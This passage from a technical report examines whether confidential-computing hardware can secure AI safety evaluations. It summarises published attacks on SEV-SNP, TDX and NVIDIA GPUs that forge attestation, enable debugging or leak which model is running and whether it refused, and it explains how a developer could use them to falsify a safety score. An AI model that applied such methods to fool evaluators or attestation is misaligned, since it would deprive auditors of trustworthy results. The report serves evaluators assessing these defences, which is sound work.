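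The four registers that record software loaded later would not expose the forgery. The firmware makes the first entries in them, so a verifier trusts the entries only if the launch measurement matches the expected firmware. An attacker's firmware could record the hash of the expected operating system and run a different one.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode protects the other customer but does not prevent the forged measurement. If the attacker writes to the victim's control structure with the wrong key, the authentication tag does not match and the processor detects the change. But when the attacker writes to their own control structure, the key is correct and the processor computes a valid tag. The old page-table entries also pass the integrity check, because a dropped write leaves both the old data and its tag in place. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the debug attack as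 working only in the default mode and the forged measurement as working in both.

An auditor who requires cryptographic integrity may therefore protect its questions from this debug attack while they are inside a genuine testing program. But the developer can still present a fake testing program as the real one, and cryptographic integrity does not protect questions the auditor sends to the fake program.

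DDRop also works against server SGX and SEV-SNP, but the published results for AMD are narrower. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that they can make SEV-SNP virtual machines use old data. They report forged attestation only on TDX. Even without forging attestation, an attacker could falsify a safety score under a genuine measurement if they managed to drop the right updates to the count of toxic answers.

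### Why replacing keys does not help

Intel can make a stolen PCK useless by revoking its certificate and issuing the machine a new key. A thief who still has the server might steal the new key too if the weakness remains, but they would have to repeat the attack.

Replacing the signing key does not stop an attacker who forges measurements on genuine hardware. The attacker does not need to steal the key, because the processor itself signs the false measurement it reads from memory, and it would do the same with a new key. The vendor could revoke the machine's certificate, but it would first have to identify the machine, and a valid signature does not show that the measurement is false. The attacker could then move the interposer to another server.

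Unlike an attacker with a stolen key, one who forges measurements must produce each false report on a working TEE server where they have replaced the measurement. This may slow down someone who wants to impersonate hundreds of machines, but it hardly hinders a developer who already owns the server and needs one good score. The false virtual machine can keep requesting reports for as long as it runs, so one forged measurement could support many false results.

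A verifier can protect itself against BadRAM by requiring AMD's newer firmware, because the attestation report includes the firmware version. It has no similar check for Battering RAM or DDRop. Battering RAM worked on AMD servers that already had the update, and a TDX report does not show whether an interposer dropped a write while the virtual machine was starting.

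## Attacks by the host's software on confidential virtual machines

Someone who controls a server's software can often break into its confidential virtual machines without tampering with the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich published five such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP: RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior. In tests of Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, genuine AMD chips signed attestation reports with false measurements. Researchers have published fewer software attacks on Intel's TDX, though outsiders also know less about how it works.

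### The reverse map table

In AMD's earlier designs, a hostile hypervisor could change its page tables to map one of a virtual machine's addresses to a different encrypted page, causing the virtual machine to read the wrong data.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the reverse map table (RMP), the table of page owners that BadRAM edited. For every 4 KB page of physical memory, the RMP records who owns the page and at which of the owner's addresses it belongs. After translating an address, the processor looks up the page's entry and blocks the access if either detail is wrong. Suppose a testing program keeps its count of toxic answers on its page 7, and the hypervisor tries to substitute another of the program's pages:

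| Page requested | Physical page, according to the hypervisor | RMP entry for that physical page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42 | Testing machine, page 7 | Allowed |
| 7 | 58 | Testing machine, page 9 | Blocked |

The RMP also stops the hypervisor from writing to the virtual machine's pages. A separate unit, the IOMMU, applies the same rules to devices such as graphics cards.

The table sits in ordinary main memory, so some of its entries cover the pages that hold the table itself and block the hypervisor from writing to them. AMD's Secure Processor fills in these entries when the host turns on SEV-SNP. Until then, the hypervisor can write to that memory freely. If these entries are wrong at the start, the hypervisor can edit the rest of the table later.

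An attacker who gets past the RMP can target the guest context page, a page of records that the Secure Processor keeps for each virtual machine. It holds the machine's measurement and a setting that determines whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. The Secure Processor encrypts this page but does not check whether anyone has altered it. The attacker can therefore turn on debugging, or replace the measurement as BadRAM did.

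### CacheWarp: discarding writes in the cache

CacheWarp makes a virtual machine use old data without tampering with the RMP. When a program changes data, the processor keeps the new version in its cache and copies it to main memory later. The hypervisor can run an instruction that empties the cache without copying anything back. A hostile hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine just after an important write, uses this instruction to discard the write, and lets the machine continue with the old value.

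The researchers used this against sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands as the administrator. Sudo keeps the user's ID in a variable that starts at 0, which is also the administrator's ID, and later writes the user's real ID to it. Discarding that write made sudo treat an ordinary user as the administrator, which gave that user full control without a password. The researchers also logged in to an OpenSSH server without a valid password and recovered an entire RSA key from an Intel cryptographic library.

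Like DDRop, CacheWarp could discard an update to a safety test's count of toxic answers without changing the attestation measurement. AMD responded with microcode and firmware updates.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) describes another way to corrupt a running virtual machine. The host shifts the machine's stack pointer, which marks where the current function keeps its data and the address to return to. An attacker can use this to extract secrets and gain higher privileges inside the machine.

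### RMPocalypse: corrupting the table during set-up

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited a gap in how SEV-SNP sets up the RMP. The RMP is supposed to protect itself, but it cannot do so until the Secure Processor has finished writing it. The safeguards meant to keep the hypervisor out until then were incomplete, so the hypervisor could corrupt the table with a single 8-byte write at the right moment.

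The attack defeated all of SEV-SNP's guarantees, including attestation, on every generation of processors that supports it (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). AMD fixed the flaw in firmware, but the fix covered only this way of corrupting the table.

### Fabricked: diverting the Secure Processor's writes

A modern server processor consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. AMD connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric, which carries memory requests between the cores, the Secure Processor, main memory and devices. Devices have their own address ranges, so the fabric needs two sets of routing rules, one for main memory and one for devices.

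When the server boots, the Secure Processor writes the memory rules and locks them. It then starts an ordinary core to run the BIOS. The BIOS writes the device rules, because the motherboard's manufacturer knows which devices the board contains. It should finish by requesting that the Secure Processor lock these rules too. However, SEV-SNP's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, and the server's operator may be able to replace it.

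In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde modified a BIOS so that it never requested the lock, and SEV-SNP still started normally. They then found that the fabric checks the device rules when the Secure Processor requests main memory, although it ignores them when an ordinary core does. This difference was unexpected. Until then, control of the device rules had seemed harmless, because SEV-SNP does not use device addresses for anything important.

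The attack uses this difference to keep the Secure Processor's writes from reaching the RMP:

1. The hypervisor fills the memory reserved for the RMP with entries of its choice.
2. It adds a device rule that covers the same addresses but leads to a place where no device answers.
3. It asks the Secure Processor to turn on SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor writes the correct entries, the fabric discards them, and the start-up procedure reports success.
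4. The hypervisor removes the false rule. The processor now enforces the hypervisor's version of the table.

The hypervisor can then overwrite the guest context page of any virtual machine. As in DDRop, it can only scramble the encrypted debug setting, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. In 1,006 runs, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts.

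The attacker can wait until the verifier has accepted a report that lists debugging as off and has sent its secrets, then copy those secrets or change the test's score.

The researchers also forged measurements by restoring a recorded one, as in BadRAM. This worked every time.

Schlüter and colleagues tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. Some motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by the manufacturer, which could stop a technician from installing a modified one. But SEV-SNP does not interact with this protection, and some cloud companies use their own motherboard designs. A developer who wants to forge a safety score could buy a motherboard that accepts any BIOS, as the researchers did.

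The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. They proposed that the Secure Processor turn on SEV-SNP only after locking the device rules and checking them again. AMD has since fixed the flaw. The researchers could not tell whether the order in which the fabric checks its rules was a hardware fault or intentional.

### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

In Fabricked, the diverted writes disappear. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, sent them to components inside the processor.

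These components have settings that control the whole chip. The hypervisor lacks the privileges to change many of them, but it can move a component's address range so that it overlaps with main memory. The hypervisor then starts its own virtual machine with debugging allowed, and sends the Secure Processor a request to write data into that machine's memory. The request is permitted, so it passes the Secure Processor's checks. But the fabric delivers the data to the component instead, with the Secure Processor's privileges, which are the highest on the chip. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, because a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of a program that lacks it.

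Giersfeld and colleagues used this method to stop the IOMMU from checking the RMP. An ordinary graphics card under the hypervisor's control could then read and write protected memory, including the guest context page. The researchers used it to turn on debugging and to forge measurements:

| Step | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the IOMMU's checks (once each time the server starts) | 133 ms | 137.8 ms |
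| Turn on debugging | 3.2 ms | 25 ms |
| Replace a measurement | 1.1 ms | 2.1 ms |

Turning on debugging succeeded in all 100,000 trials. The first attempt worked about half the time, taking 1.3 ms on average. The rare case that needed 18 attempts took 25 ms. The researchers summarise their attacks as 100% accurate and taking 1 to 25 ms, but this summary leaves out the first step.

BreakFAST works on Zen 4 and Zen 5. It does not need a modified BIOS, so an intruder who has remotely taken over a cloud provider's hypervisor might also be able to use it. The victim is unlikely to notice, because the hypervisor pauses the virtual machine during the attack and restores the original guest context page before the machine resumes.

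A core's cache may hold a newer version of some data than main memory does. Normally, when the Secure Processor reads or writes main memory, the chip checks the cores' caches so that every component sees the same data. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *STALEUS* that the hypervisor can change a setting to turn off this check for the Secure Processor. The attack does not divert any requests.

Afterwards, the Secure Processor may read outdated data from main memory. Its writes may also be overwritten, because a core's cache may still hold an older version of the same data, which the CPU will eventually copy to main memory.

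With this method, Schlüter and Shinde forged the guest context page and turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. They could then insert code and weaken the Linux random number generator. A weakened generator could expose ECDSA signing keys, which are safe only if the one-time number used in each signature is unpredictable. The guest context page also holds the measurement, so an attacker could probably forge attestation reports the same way.

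*Staleus* (2026), the attack's project page, reports a 100% success rate on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors the researchers tested. The attacker only needs to control the hypervisor. The researchers told AMD about BreakFAST and Staleus in September 2025, and AMD acknowledged both.

*Mior* (2026) also targets the moment when the Secure Processor writes the RMP. The researchers believe that the Secure Processor reads the entries back to check them, which would expose an attack that only discarded the writes. They therefore diverted the writes to a graphics card's memory, which stored the entries and returned them when read. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real RMP stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself.

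According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers turned on debugging in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine's reports describe a harmless one. Both attacks worked with AMD's ciphertext hiding enabled, because the debugging commands decrypt the data for the attacker.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card, which a server that tests large AI models would usually contain. The team ran the attack only on a Zen 5 EPYC 9135 but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not prevent Mior, which exploits a different flaw.

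More flaws of this kind seem likely. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, by the group behind these attacks, traces the problem to untrusted software's control over the fabric's settings. On ordinary servers, the BIOS and hypervisor are trusted to configure the fabric correctly. Confidential computing treats both as hostile but still lets them change many of the same settings. These settings affect dozens of interdependent components, and the researchers argue that nobody can test every combination.

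### Skyfall: sampling data left in the cache

Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior in November 2026, reads protected data without changing the RMP. A team from ETH Zurich and Google found it.

It exploits a shortcut in how AMD processors search their L1 cache. The cache consists of sets, each with several slots, called ways. An address determines which set its data goes in, but the data could be in any of that set's ways. To save time, the processor predicts the way from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, before it finishes checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the processor may briefly work with the wrong data, which leaves timing traces like those in the speculative attacks on SGX.

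AMD disclosed earlier leaks of this type, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. Those attacks relied on collisions between ordinary programs' virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and some of its internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose an ordinary address whose micro-tag matches that of protected data.

The attacker can sample protected data only while it is in the cache. Whenever the hypervisor hands control to a virtual machine, the processor loads the machine's saved registers. If the hypervisor deliberately makes this step fail, some of the saved data stays in the cache without the usual clean-up, and the attacker can sample it.

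The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they modified the machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. An attacker could not do this to a customer's machine without changing its measurement, and would instead have to interrupt the machine repeatedly until the key appeared. The researchers say the SEV-Step tool makes this possible.

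Skyfall does not change data or forge attestation reports. But if a developer stored a model's weights on an encrypted disk, a stolen disk key could expose the weights.

Other attacks infer secrets from side channels. SecurityWeek describes CounterSEVeillance, which repeatedly interrupts an SEV-SNP machine and reads the processor's performance counters, which track events such as executed instructions and cache misses. In *SNPeek*, its response to a toolkit for finding such leaks, AMD says they fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD recommends constant-time code and notes that Zen 5 has a feature to protect the counters.

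### Software attacks on Intel TDX

TDX has no reverse map table and relies on the TDX module to manage the page tables for private memory. The module also has a defense against single-stepping, the kind of repeated interruption that SGX-Step uses against enclaves. It measures how long the virtual machine ran before each interruption and, if the time is suspiciously short, lets it run a small, random number of additional instructions before returning control to the host.

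TDXdown (2024), by Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, defeated this protection in two ways. The first was to slow the processor so that a single instruction took long enough to seem normal. The second used a leak in the protection itself, which, once triggered, revealed how many instructions the virtual machine had run. This count was enough to attack ECDSA in the WolfSSL library, because the number of instructions it ran depended partly on the secret one-time number. Single-stepping exposed a similar leak in OpenSSL.

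These attacks do not change the virtual machine's data or forge its measurement. Intel updated the TDX module to prevent the single-stepping attack. Constant-time code also keeps the instruction count from revealing secrets.

A hostile host can also send a virtual machine false interrupts. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reports that an attack called Heckler, which targets both SEV-SNP and TDX, used such interrupts to alter data and control flow inside confidential virtual machines. Linux developers changed the kernel to block the attack. Because the fix is in the kernel rather than the processor's firmware, a verifier can check for it through the measurement of the virtual machine's kernel.

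In a joint review of TDX published in February 2026, Google and Intel found a more serious flaw in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. A hostile host could turn on debugging during the move and read the machine's entire decrypted state. Since migration can happen after attestation, the machine might already hold its owner's secrets. Intel fixed the flaw.

Research on TDX side channels also continued in 2026. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) is a notice about a study of what real-world workloads reveal.

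None of these software attacks forged a TDX measurement. TEE.fail and DDRop did, but both needed an interposer. TDX may be better protected against hostile software, but researchers have had less opportunity to test it. Schlüter and colleagues could not check whether Intel's interconnect has flaws like AMD's because Intel does not publish how it works. They cite a Google Project Zero review that considered a malicious BIOS and found no weakness in TDX, but the reviewers said the design was hard to evaluate without specifications and source code.

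### Which fixes a verifier can check

An SEV-SNP report includes the versions of the Secure Processor's firmware and the processor's microcode. A TDX report includes the version of the TDX module. If the vendor raises these version numbers when it fixes a flaw, a verifier can reject machines without the fix.

| Attack | Processors | What it achieves | Fix, and what a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
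| CacheWarp | AMD, up to Zen 3 | Reverses writes; steals keys | Microcode and firmware versions |
| RMPocalypse | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Reads memory; forges measurements | Firmware version |
| Fabricked | Zen 5 | Reads and changes memory; forges measurements | Firmware version |
| BreakFAST | Zen 4 and 5 | Reads and changes memory; forges measurements | AMD advisory; a firmware fix would show in the version |
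| Staleus | Zen 4 and 5 | Reads and changes memory | AMD advisory; a firmware fix would show in the version |
| Mior | Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Reads and changes memory; forges measurements | Firmware version |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Reads registers and keys | Microcode version |
| TDXdown | Intel processors with TDX | Leaks signing keys | TDX module version |

This check should remain useful even against attacks that forge measurements. In Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, the attacker replaces the measurement but does not obtain the signing key. The Secure Processor still adds its own firmware version to each report, so a machine with old firmware cannot easily pass for an updated one.

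The attestation report does not include the BIOS version, so a verifier cannot tell whether the operator has modified the BIOS. A fix that exists only in the BIOS would therefore not protect against the operator.

Fixes also take time to reach servers. AMD lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. But The Hacker News reported in November that AMD planned to give server manufacturers the Skyfall platform firmware that month and the Mior platform firmware in December. A verifier who required both fixes immediately might have to reject most AMD servers.

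On AMD's Milan (Zen 3) processors, a verifier cannot rely on the version number, because an attacker who has the chip's root seed can claim any version.

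## What GPU confidential computing protects and what it leaks

To test a large model, the confidential virtual machine has to send the model's weights to a GPU. NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode encrypts the weights, questions and answers as they travel between the two. Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University found that some information about this traffic stays in plaintext that a hostile host can read. Three other studies tested attacks on ordinary workloads, not confidential virtual machines. In those studies, one user of a shared machine worked out what another was doing, including the length of a language model's answers and whether it had refused a request. None of the four studies extracted a model's weights or changed its answers.

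### From the virtual machine to GPU memory

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the weights travel through a staging buffer that both can reach. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the route:

1. **Private memory.** The weights start in the virtual machine's memory, which the CPU encrypts. Software inside the virtual machine sees them in plaintext.
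2. **Staging buffer.** NVIDIA's software encrypts a copy of the weights with a key that it shares with the GPU, adds an authentication tag and places the result in the buffer. The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext.
3. **PCIe.** The GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory, fetch the ciphertext over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU.
4. **GPU memory.** The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the weights into a protected region of GPU memory. They stay there in plaintext while the GPU uses them, and a firewall keeps the host out.

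The model's answers return by the same route in reverse.

PCIe traffic has stronger encryption than main memory. It uses AES-GCM, which, much like the encryption in client SGX, has an authentication tag and a counter that keeps repeated data from producing repeated ciphertext. The receiver also keeps its own count and ignores any counter that arrives with the message. If an attacker resends message 5, the GPU decrypts it as message 6, and if the attacker drops message 5, the GPU decrypts message 6 as message 5. In both cases the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message. Attacks that use repeated ciphertexts, replayed data or dropped writes, which defeated the protection of server memory, should therefore fail on PCIe.

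However, the virtual machine stores its copies of the keys in its own memory, along with the weights. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100, including 32 for the copy engines. A host that can read the virtual machine's memory, for example by turning on debugging, gets these keys and everything they protect.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which the host could otherwise use to inspect and configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of this register space, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matter.

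NVIDIA's confidential mode also closes some other routes of attack by turning off the GPU's debugging port and performance counters and limiting remote management to basic information about the card's health. A separate developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

### Hopper and Blackwell

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 40 billion parameters would fill it. Larger models must be compressed or split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections.

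Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. A confidential virtual machine can use a single Hopper GPU or take over all eight GPUs and four NVLink switches in certain servers. NVIDIA calls the second arrangement Protected PCIe because it encrypts only the PCIe traffic. NVIDIA says attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, but attestation only establishes which devices are present and how they are configured.

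Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who intercepted NVLink traffic might be able to read or alter it. In a safety test, altering the intermediate results could change the model's answers while every measurement stayed correct. Gu and colleagues did not try this attack, which would require access to high-speed connections inside the server.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, but NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still limited each confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA has since lifted the limit, and its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs on HGX B200 and B300 systems. A user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, reported running eight B200 GPUs with encrypted links.

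| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to and from the CPU | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted and authenticated |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Behind a firewall; release notes mention no encryption for the B200 |
| Traffic between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPUs per confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a server | Up to eight |

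The H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor, which makes it hard to attach a device between them. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell server card, uses external memory chips and, according to NVIDIA's release notes, encrypts the traffic to them. NVIDIA does not mention in the notes whether the card can also detect altered or outdated data, which server memory encryption did not do adequately.

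Blackwell is also designed to work without the staging buffer. With a compatible CPU, the GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe connection. Linux added initial support for this in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both generations.

Confidential mode reduces speed only slightly. When NVIDIA ran a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on an HGX B300 system, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The company advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best of these results. Even a 7.5% reduction should be acceptable for a safety test.

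### What the host can see on an H100

Gu and colleagues carried out the most detailed of the four studies, and the only one to examine GPU confidential mode. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They assumed the attacker was a hostile host that could read and change anything in the staging buffers.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of some of its drivers, but not the GPU's firmware or most of CUDA, the software that applications use to run programs on the GPU. The researchers added logging to the open drivers. To study the closed parts, they substituted a modified encryption library that recorded when CUDA used it and with which keys. They also copied the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what an attacker would see.

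They used NVIDIA's developer kit to translate the logged commands into readable names, which covered 1,588 command types. A hostile host cannot read the commands this way, because the logging ran inside the virtual machine, where the commands are still in plaintext.

The researchers identified six routes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Traffic | What the host can see | What the host might change |
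|---|---|---|
| Driver commands and replies | Sequence numbers and queue positions, but not contents | The order of commands, or whether they run once, twice or not at all |
| Small memory transfers by the driver | Timing that depends on size | No problem found |
| Reports of memory errors | A pointer that moves with each new error | No problem found |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | One set-up queue; the rest is encrypted or inside the GPU | The set-up queue, though the GPU checks that its commands are signed |
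| Commands to erase GPU memory | The commands, which are signed but not encrypted | The signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown | Unknown |

The GPU driver encrypts each command before placing it in a queue in shared memory, but leaves the surrounding records in plaintext. These include a table of 129 memory addresses for locating every part of the command and reply queues. The host can use the table to see which entry is active and how many messages have passed, but it cannot read the commands or write valid new ones.

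However, it might be able to interfere with the queue. The driver and GPU track their place in the queue with two unprotected pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that changing these pointers could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which they describe as a possible, partial loss of integrity. They did not use this to change a program's result.

The host cannot alter commands to erase GPU memory, because a security processor on the GPU checks their signatures. But this processor can only decrypt, and it sends its completion signal in plaintext. By forging that signal, the host might make the driver treat memory as erased when it still holds sensitive data.

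The timing leak comes from small transfers that the driver makes through the GPU's management processor. The researchers recorded 4,394 of these over the life of one virtual machine and measured how long transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes took. Transfer time varied little up to 256 bytes, but 4,096-byte transfers took much longer. The host can see when each command starts and finishes, so it could estimate how much data the driver moved. The leak concerns the driver's own management traffic, because large data such as model weights should go through the copy engines instead.

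The study provides the least evidence about the most important route, which runs through CUDA, the closed-source software that handles the weights, questions and answers. The researchers saw CUDA fetch and use encryption keys for the copy engines, which fits NVIDIA's description. But they could not follow the data all the way, so their account of how CUDA protects it is informed speculation. An evaluator has to rely on NVIDIA's claim that nothing sensitive travels in plaintext.

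Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, but their paper does not record a reply. They recommend encrypting the queue records and making transfer times either constant or noisy.

### What another user of the machine can measure

In the other three studies, the attacker was another user of the same machine, with no control over the host. Each attack relied on a shared component that became slower or busier when the victim used it.

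**NVLink traffic.** In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured traffic on the NVLink connections between GPUs. They timed their own transfers, which slowed down when the victim's GPU was also using the link. They also read performance counters, some of which added up all the traffic on a link, including other users'.

With the counters, an attacker on the same system could tell with about 98% accuracy which of 18 applications the victim was running. The researchers also identified which of fifty 3D characters a victim was rendering, because each produced a different pattern of transfers. On Google Cloud this worked even between separate virtual machines, with an F1 score above 88%. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false identifications.

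The researchers used P100 and V100 GPUs, which predate Hopper, so they did not test the attack against confidential mode. Hopper's confidential modes leave little opportunity for it, because a virtual machine with one GPU sends nothing to other GPUs, and one with all eight shares its links with nobody. On Blackwell, two customers might each take some of the GPUs in a server. NVLink encryption would hide the contents of their traffic, but not necessarily its volume. Confidential mode turns off the victim's performance counters, but the attackers on Google Cloud read the counters on their own GPU, which need not be in confidential mode. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer switched connections that Blackwell servers use.

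**Page migration.** *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a timing attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU. When the GPU has accessed a region of main memory 256 times, the driver moves part of it into GPU memory. Two users can share the GPU through partitions that are supposed to be isolated, but the same driver handles both users' requests. The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and times each one. Delays show when the victim is also keeping the driver busy.

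A classifier trained on these delays identified which of 20 language models the victim was running, with about 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained it on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%. They could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, in a test of 20 prompts to one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one prompt at a time. The delays would be harder to interpret on a busy service that handles many prompts together.

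NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information was coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not depend on a shared NVLink connection.

The attack does not apply directly to an attested test. NVIDIA lists only Intel and AMD processors as hosts for confidential mode, so the GH200's Arm CPU would not qualify. NVIDIA's current confidential modes also assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine, which runs its own copy of the driver. The attacker would therefore have no partition on the same GPU and no shared driver to delay.

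**Main memory.** *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs less sharing. The attacker and victim used separate GPUs with no link between them, but both GPUs accessed main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker timed its own reads.

The signal depended more on how many different memory pages the victim touched than on how much data it moved. At the same 4 GB per second, transfers spread over a large region slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while transfers to a small region had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this to the IOMMU, which translates the addresses that devices use. When a GPU touches many pages, the IOMMU looks up more translations in main memory, and these lookups compete with the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared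 when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer keeps the memory busy for longer. Song and colleagues used this to rank answers by length, with a correlation of 0.99, for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also inferred whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers, so guessing would score 0.5.

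This result depends on several conditions:

- The model must write to main memory continuously while it generates text, as it does when it is too large for the GPU and keeps some of its data there. A production system that sent its data in bursts did not leak enough to measure.
- Refusals must be consistently shorter than other answers, which is not true of every model.
- The attacker must be able to tell where one answer ends and the next begins. This failed for about a third of newly started victim programs.
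- Both GPUs must use the same memory controller. With separate controllers, the attacker's read times changed by less than a nanosecond.

The researchers isolated the two users with separate processes, containers and user accounts. Confidential mode would encrypt the victim's data, but the data would still pass through main memory, so the attack might work. However, a small staging buffer that the driver keeps reusing might touch too few pages to produce a signal. Putting the two users on separate memory controllers is an effective defence, but in a confidential setting the untrusted host decides where each virtual machine runs.

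A hostile host may not need any of these methods. The staging buffer is in memory that the host can read, so the host can see when new ciphertext arrives and how much of it there is. Gu and colleagues did not test whether this reveals the length of a language model's answers, but the encryption is not designed to hide that length.

### What a leak costs an evaluation

None of these attacks exposed any text, which is what an auditor with secret questions most needs to protect. Question lengths are less sensitive, but they could still identify a test. An attacker who suspected that an auditor was using a particular published question set could compare the lengths of its questions, in order, with the traffic. This would not work for questions the attacker had never seen.

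The weights also stayed secret. Gu and colleagues report that researchers had reconstructed neural networks by watching the PCIe connection before GPU confidential mode existed. Encryption makes this much harder. PAGE404 did identify which model was running, which could still matter to a developer who wanted to keep an unreleased model's existence secret, but an attacker can recognise only models it has already studied.

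Refusals are the most relevant of the leaked outputs, because many safety tests count them. Even at 0.955, most of the attacker's refusal flags can be wrong when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 500 prompts, and the attacker is right 95.5% of the time about both refusals and ordinary answers. The attacker would flag about 11 of the 12 refusals, but also about 22 of the 488 ordinary answers, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If the model refused half the prompts, fewer than one flag in 20 would be wrong.

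Knowing that a model refused question 212 is of little use to someone who does not know the question. A developer who has both the questions and the refusals could train the model on the questions it got wrong, but, as with other leaks, the current score would still be correct.

### Could an attacker change the score?

To change the score, an attacker must alter the computation or replace the GPU's attestation report. The most direct way is to break into the confidential virtual machine, which controls the GPU and receives its output. An attacker can also present a report from another GPU. Neither attack requires a flaw in the GPU.

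Two of the weaknesses described above might also let an attacker falsify a test score. A host might interfere with the H100's command queue, or someone with access to the hardware might alter plaintext NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs. Researchers have not shown that either method can produce a chosen score. Skipped commands and random changes would be more likely to crash the test or make the model produce nonsense.

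Faults in GPU memory are a more established threat. Nazaraliyev and colleagues list five recent attacks that use Rowhammer to flip bits in GPU memory. The first, GPUHammer, made machine-learning models less accurate. GPUBreach and GeForge corrupted the GPU's page tables to gain higher privileges, and GPUThor worked even on GPUs with error-correcting memory. Changing a model's weights after the testing program had hashed them would produce a false score with a genuine attestation report.

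It is unclear whether these attacks threaten an attested test. GPUHammer targeted GDDR memory, while the H100 uses a different type of memory, housed inside the GPU package. In confidential mode, neither the host nor other users can reach the protected region of GPU memory, so an attacker would also need another way to run code on the GPU.

NVIDIA's stated goals for physical protection are broader than what its partners Intel and AMD promise. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, which they define as ensuring that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code. NVIDIA's encryption covers PCIe, but DDR memory belongs to the CPU. TEE.fail succeeded against DDR memory, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what they protect against, so NVIDIA's goal is not met in practice.

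NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the GPU's package to probe its internal connections or memory, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They also cite research on spying on GPUs through their electromagnetic emissions, though such attacks on GPU hardware typically assume the attacker already has direct access.

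Neither NVIDIA's documents nor these four studies report a test of voltage faults, Rowhammer or memory probing on an H100 or B200 in confidential mode. Researchers broke Intel's and AMD's protections only after years of hands-on testing, so the lack of such results for GPUs is not evidence that GPUs are safer.

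## Reports from the wrong machine: relay, diversion and proof of location

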